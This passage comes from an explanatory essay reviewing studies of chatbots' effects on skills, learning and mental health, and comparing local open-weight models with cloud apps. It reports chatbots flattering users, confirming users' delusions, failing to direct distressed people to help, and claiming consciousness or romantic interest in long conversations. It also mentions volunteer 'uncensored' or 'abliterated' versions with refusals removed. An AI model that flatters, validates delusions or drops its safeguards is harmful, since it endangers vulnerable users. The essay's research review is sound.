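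The finding is compatible with the gains in the trials, because a student may learn more per hour with a chatbot and still learn less overall by working fewer hours. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students that supports this. AI users who spent as long on their homework as other students did equally well on exams, and most of the loss was among those who finished fastest.

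Rismanchian and colleagues contrast their result with the effects of calculators, spreadsheets and search engines, which they say brought efficiency without a similar loss of knowledge, but they don't test this. Lee and colleagues note that the evidence for "digital amnesia", the idea that people remember less because they can look things up, is largely inconclusive. The comparison with older tools therefore gives little evidence either way about whether AI is harmful.

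Most of the trials were much shorter. The Sierra Leone programme ran for eight weeks and the Turkish one had four sessions, while Contractor and Reyes tested their students again after a week. The MIT study lasted four months, but each person wrote only three or four essays in that time. None of these studies can show how daily use affects a person over several years.

### Losing a skill one already had

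People who stop practising a skill may lose some of it. Lee and colleagues cite an old observation about automation, that when a machine handles the routine cases, its operator is out of practice for the difficult ones.

The main evidence that relying on AI weakens skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software in late 2021 to help doctors spot polyps. They compared examinations of 1,443 patients, all done without the software, from the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

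Doctors performing colonoscopies without AI found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the software was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. That is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills*. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The doctors were experienced, according to Reiss in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, so the result can't be explained by trainees who had never learned the skill.

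Other changes could still explain part of the fall. The study compared two periods, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have differed between them in ways the researchers didn't measure. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may instead have looked less carefully because they had grown used to the AI's help, and that habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

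Research by Okumura and colleagues on the same kind of software suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about the study, calls its results a reassuring signal that doctors learn over time from working with the software.

The colonoscopy software marks suspicious spots on a screen, which is very different from a chatbot drafting letters or writing code. Contractor and Reyes cite mixed results for work closer to what chatbots do. Senior patent lawyers who had used an AI drafting assistant did better work afterwards without it, while junior ones showed no improvement. Customer support staff also seem to have learned from the AI that advised them. These studies measured improvement, so they can't rule out that other skills faded, but they show that working with AI doesn't always leave people worse at working alone.

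The risk is probably greatest for skills that people need rarely but urgently, such as spotting an error in code that an agent wrote, and for people who have stopped doing the work themselves. These people can check whether their skills have weakened by occasionally doing part of the work without AI and comparing the result with their earlier unaided work. A programmer might fix every tenth bug by hand. If that has become noticeably harder, it makes sense to fix more of them that way.

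## Does running the model locally change the effects on the mind?

Running a chatbot on a laptop instead of in the cloud probably does little by itself to change its effects on the mind, because the same model writes the same kind of reply wherever it runs. But people who switch usually get a different model and different software too. Local programs usually have no advertising or targets for keeping people chatting, but also no crisis detection, age checks or parental controls.

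| Possible effect | Where it comes from | With a local model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement and flattery | The model's training and the app's instructions | Depends on the model |
| Poor replies to people in crisis | The model and any filters around it | Depends on the model, usually with no filter |
| Pressure to keep chatting | The company's business | Usually absent |
| Losing a chatbot one is attached to | The company's decisions | The owner keeps the file |
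| Learning less, or seeing less of other people | The user's habits | No obvious change |

### Flattery comes with the download

A model's weights store what it learned in training, so a model that tends to flatter users will still do so when run locally. Small models might flatter less. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites an early study in which larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. But small open-weight models have done badly in tests with vulnerable users.

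In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) invented 30 users based on 40 reported cases of chatbots reinforcing delusions. A language model played each user in 16-turn conversations, in which the user became more distressed and finally mentioned self-harm or harming someone else. Each user had two versions, one with a delusion, such as believing that the chatbot was a god, and one without.

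| Model | Replies that confirmed the delusion |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 (cloud) | under 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 30B (open-weight, small enough for many home computers) | 53–61% |

The small models were also less likely to direct users to help if they had a delusion. In the most dangerous part of the conversation, OLMo did so in 37% of its replies to users without a delusion and 8% of its replies to users with one. It could still detect the distress when the researchers asked it to, but it didn't act on it.

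The models' ages explain only part of the gap. The Llama models came out in 2024, but OLMo 3 and Qwen3 came out in 2025, the same year as Claude Haiku 4.5. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that the companies behind the closed models trained them on better examples of how to comfort someone without endorsing a false belief.

People who run a model at home can write its standing instructions, though this helps only a little. A general safety instruction made the open-weight models suggest getting help more often, but didn't clearly reduce how often they confirmed delusions. The only method that clearly reduced this had the model check for a delusion and write itself advice before every reply, which ordinary chat programs don't do. OLMo missed 80% of the delusional messages in that check.

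### Some open-weight models do better than cloud models

Cloud models can fail as badly as local ones. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a month, from an invented man who was gradually becoming psychotic. DeepSeek-V3, the only open-weight model in the test, never treated the messages as signs of illness. Neither did three cloud models, Claude Sonnet 4 and two versions of Gemini 2.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the successor to Claude Sonnet 4, treated them as signs of illness on day 6.

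The best result for local models comes from a test of replies to people who are suicidal or harming themselves. In *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations and listed what a good reply to each should do, such as naming a crisis line. A model's score is the share of those points its reply covers, weighted by importance.

| Model | Where people can run it | Score |
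|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | Cloud | 88% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B (Meta) | Home computer with a 24 GB graphics card | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Cloud | 76% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Cloud | 72% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Cloud | 69% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Home computer with more than 64 GB of memory | 64% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | Cloud, since its public weights are too big for most homes | 41% |

Muse Glimmer came third of 25 models. Meta trained it to imitate the larger Muse Spark, so it may have learned Muse Spark's handling of crises. Meta's models have both the highest and lowest scores in the table, so users can infer little about how a model treats someone in crisis from who made it or whether its weights are public.

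Longer replies scored higher, partly because they have room to cover more points. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, no model moved more than six places, so Muse Glimmer would still be in the top nine. They also found only weak evidence that clinicians would be happier to send higher-scoring replies.

The conversations had at most five user messages, so the result doesn't show how Muse Glimmer would handle weeks of growing delusion. Home users also run a compressed copy. According to Hugging Face's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the copy that fits a 24 GB card loses 1% on 15 common benchmarks, but that figure doesn't cover replies to people in crisis.

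### The app can make a model better or worse

Researchers can estimate the effect of a company's instructions, filters and memory features by comparing its app with its API, which gives programmers access to the model with fewer of these additions. The API is a rough stand-in for a downloaded model, since a local program also leaves out the company's additions.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested four chatbots on stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In most of the tests, other Reddit users had decided that the writer was at fault. The researchers counted replies that validated the writer, softened the criticism or accepted the writer's version of events. They also described some conflicts from each side to see whether the chatbot told both people they were in the right.

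| Chatbot | Flattering replies in the app | Flattering replies through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 82% | 64% |
| Claude | 64% | 45% |
| Gemini | 57% | 47% |
| DeepSeek | 61% | 68% |

A bare model might therefore flatter its user somewhat less than the usual app does. But DeepSeek, the only one of the four whose weights people can download, did the opposite. It told both sides they were in the right in 82% of conflicts through the API, compared with 43% on its website. The study can't show which part of each product made the difference, and some of the replies it counts as flattery may simply be kind.

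The ChatGPT app was once much safer for people with delusions than the bare model, reached through the API. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) reports 56 conversations with ChatGPT, through the app and through the API. GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in the app as through the API. With GPT-5 the gap was much smaller, and the app did slightly worse than the API.

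### What a local program leaves out

On Muse Glimmer's Hugging Face page, Meta strongly recommends using the model only as part of a larger system with extra safeguards where they are needed. The commands on that page start a chat with the model alone. If a local user mentions suicide, the reply depends entirely on the model, and no company's software can alert anyone.

Local models also lack age checks. OpenAI (2026) says it estimates which ChatGPT users are under 18 in most countries it serves. llama.cpp doesn't require an account, so a teenager with a gaming computer can use any model that fits on it. Parents can't set hours or receive alerts through the program, but they may be able to read the chats saved on the disk.

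Many licences, including Muse Glimmer's, let people change the model. Volunteers alter popular models to refuse fewer requests and publish these versions, often labelled "uncensored" or "abliterated". The changes could also make a model less likely to challenge a dangerous plan, but none of the tests above included an altered model.

Filters can also leave people in distress without an answer. In the test by Rein and colleagues, Claude Fable 5 gave a blank final reply in 7.5% of attempts. The rate was 34% when the user was growing more agitated, 13% when they showed signs of psychosis, and under 1% when they were planning suicide. The researchers couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model. The newer Fable 5.1 gave a blank final reply in 1.7% of attempts. A bare local model has no filter that could block its replies in this way.

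A company can also repair a cloud model for everyone, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025. Someone who had downloaded a model with the same fault would keep it until they heard about the problem and replaced the file. But cloud models can also change without a new name. When Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through the API in October 2025, it behaved far better than in a similar test two months earlier, although its name hadn't changed. Companies can make a model worse just as quietly, while a downloaded model stays the same until its owner changes it.

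### When the company withdraws the model

People who grow attached to a model they don't control can lose it, as happened with GPT-4o. When OpenAI permanently retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to the company. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts that at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The true number is probably several times higher, because ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

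Many GPT-4o users protested as if they were losing a friend when OpenAI replaced the model in August 2025. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a student who told Altman in the first week that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Lai read 1,482 posts from that week and found emotional attachment in 27% and reliance on GPT-4o for work in 13%. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) used a language model to sort 61,846 posts from eight months of the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping it, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship. Both samples come from people who joined a protest, so they don't show how typical such feelings are.

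Moving to another cloud model doesn't remove the risk that the company will retire it. Many people with AI partners recommended moving to Anthropic's Claude, according to PC Gamer's *People with AI partners are looking for a new home* (2026). OpenAI had tried to give GPT-5.1 more of the warmth that GPT-4o's users missed, but retired it from ChatGPT on March 11, less than a month after GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

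An open-weight model would have spared these users that loss. Anyone who runs one can copy the model file, the instructions that give the chatbot its character and the saved chats, and keep using them for as long as they have a computer that can run the model. Users couldn't do this with GPT-4o because OpenAI never published its weights. Some tried to build their own versions with OpenAI's API, but on February 17 OpenAI also removed the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT.

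A local substitute may not satisfy someone already attached to a cloud model. One user wrote of their companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*. A local model would mainly help people who started with one.

No company can retire a local model, so users can keep it indefinitely, which could also do harm. GPT-4o behaved worse than its successors with people who were losing touch with reality. In the ChatGPT app, Kirgis and colleagues found three times as much harmful behaviour from GPT-4o as from GPT-5. In the month-long test by Sterna and colleagues, GPT-4o first treated the man's messages as signs of illness on day 22, while GPT-5.1 Instant did so on day 7. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who regards it as a safety concern in itself when users are so attached to a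 model that they fight its retirement.

### Habits move to the laptop too

A student who has AI write an essay learns as little from a local model as from a cloud one. Students can tell a local model to give hints instead of answers, but they can delete that instruction in seconds. In the Turkish trial, teachers and researchers set the rules for a maths tutor that withheld answers, and it avoided the harm caused by an ordinary chatbot. A school could set similar rules for an open-weight model on its own computers.

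Slower models might make people do more for themselves, because the wait for a large local model may put them off asking trivial questions. They may also just look at their phones while they wait. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Weaker models could help or hurt. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, people who trusted AI less reported thinking more critically, so users who expect mistakes may check more carefully. But beginners often can't recognise mistakes, and a model that is wrong more often will teach them more false things. In Shen and Tamkin's study, the programmers who repeatedly had an assistant fix or check their code learned the least, so extra errors don't help if the user asks the AI to fix them.

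Researchers worry most about long emotional conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the chats of 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them. Messages in which the chatbot claimed to be conscious or declared romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. This may be because such messages keep people talking, or because the model's safeguards weaken as a conversation grows. A local model has no message limit and costs almost nothing per reply, so people have fewer reasons to stop. They may also confide more when no company can read their chats, which could be a relief or could make it easier to tell nobody else.

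### The missing comparison

The trials of chatbots and mental health didn't compare local with cloud use. The large British trial of warm and distant chatbots used an open-weight model, so its results apply to at least one model that people can download, but the participants didn't run it on their own computers.

A better trial would run for several months and randomly assign people to use an ordinary cloud app, an open-weight model through a website, or that same model on their own laptops. Any difference between the website and laptop groups would come from running the model locally, including the slower replies and greater privacy. Any difference between the website and cloud app groups would come from the model and the product. Researchers could measure loneliness and dependence, and give people tests without AI to see what they had learned.

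Severe crises are too rare for a trial of that size to measure, so simulated conversations are the practical way to study them. Rein and colleagues have published half of their conversations, 359 in all, along with the scoring code. Researchers could run these on the compressed models that people download, using the default settings of programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, and include a few "uncensored" versions.
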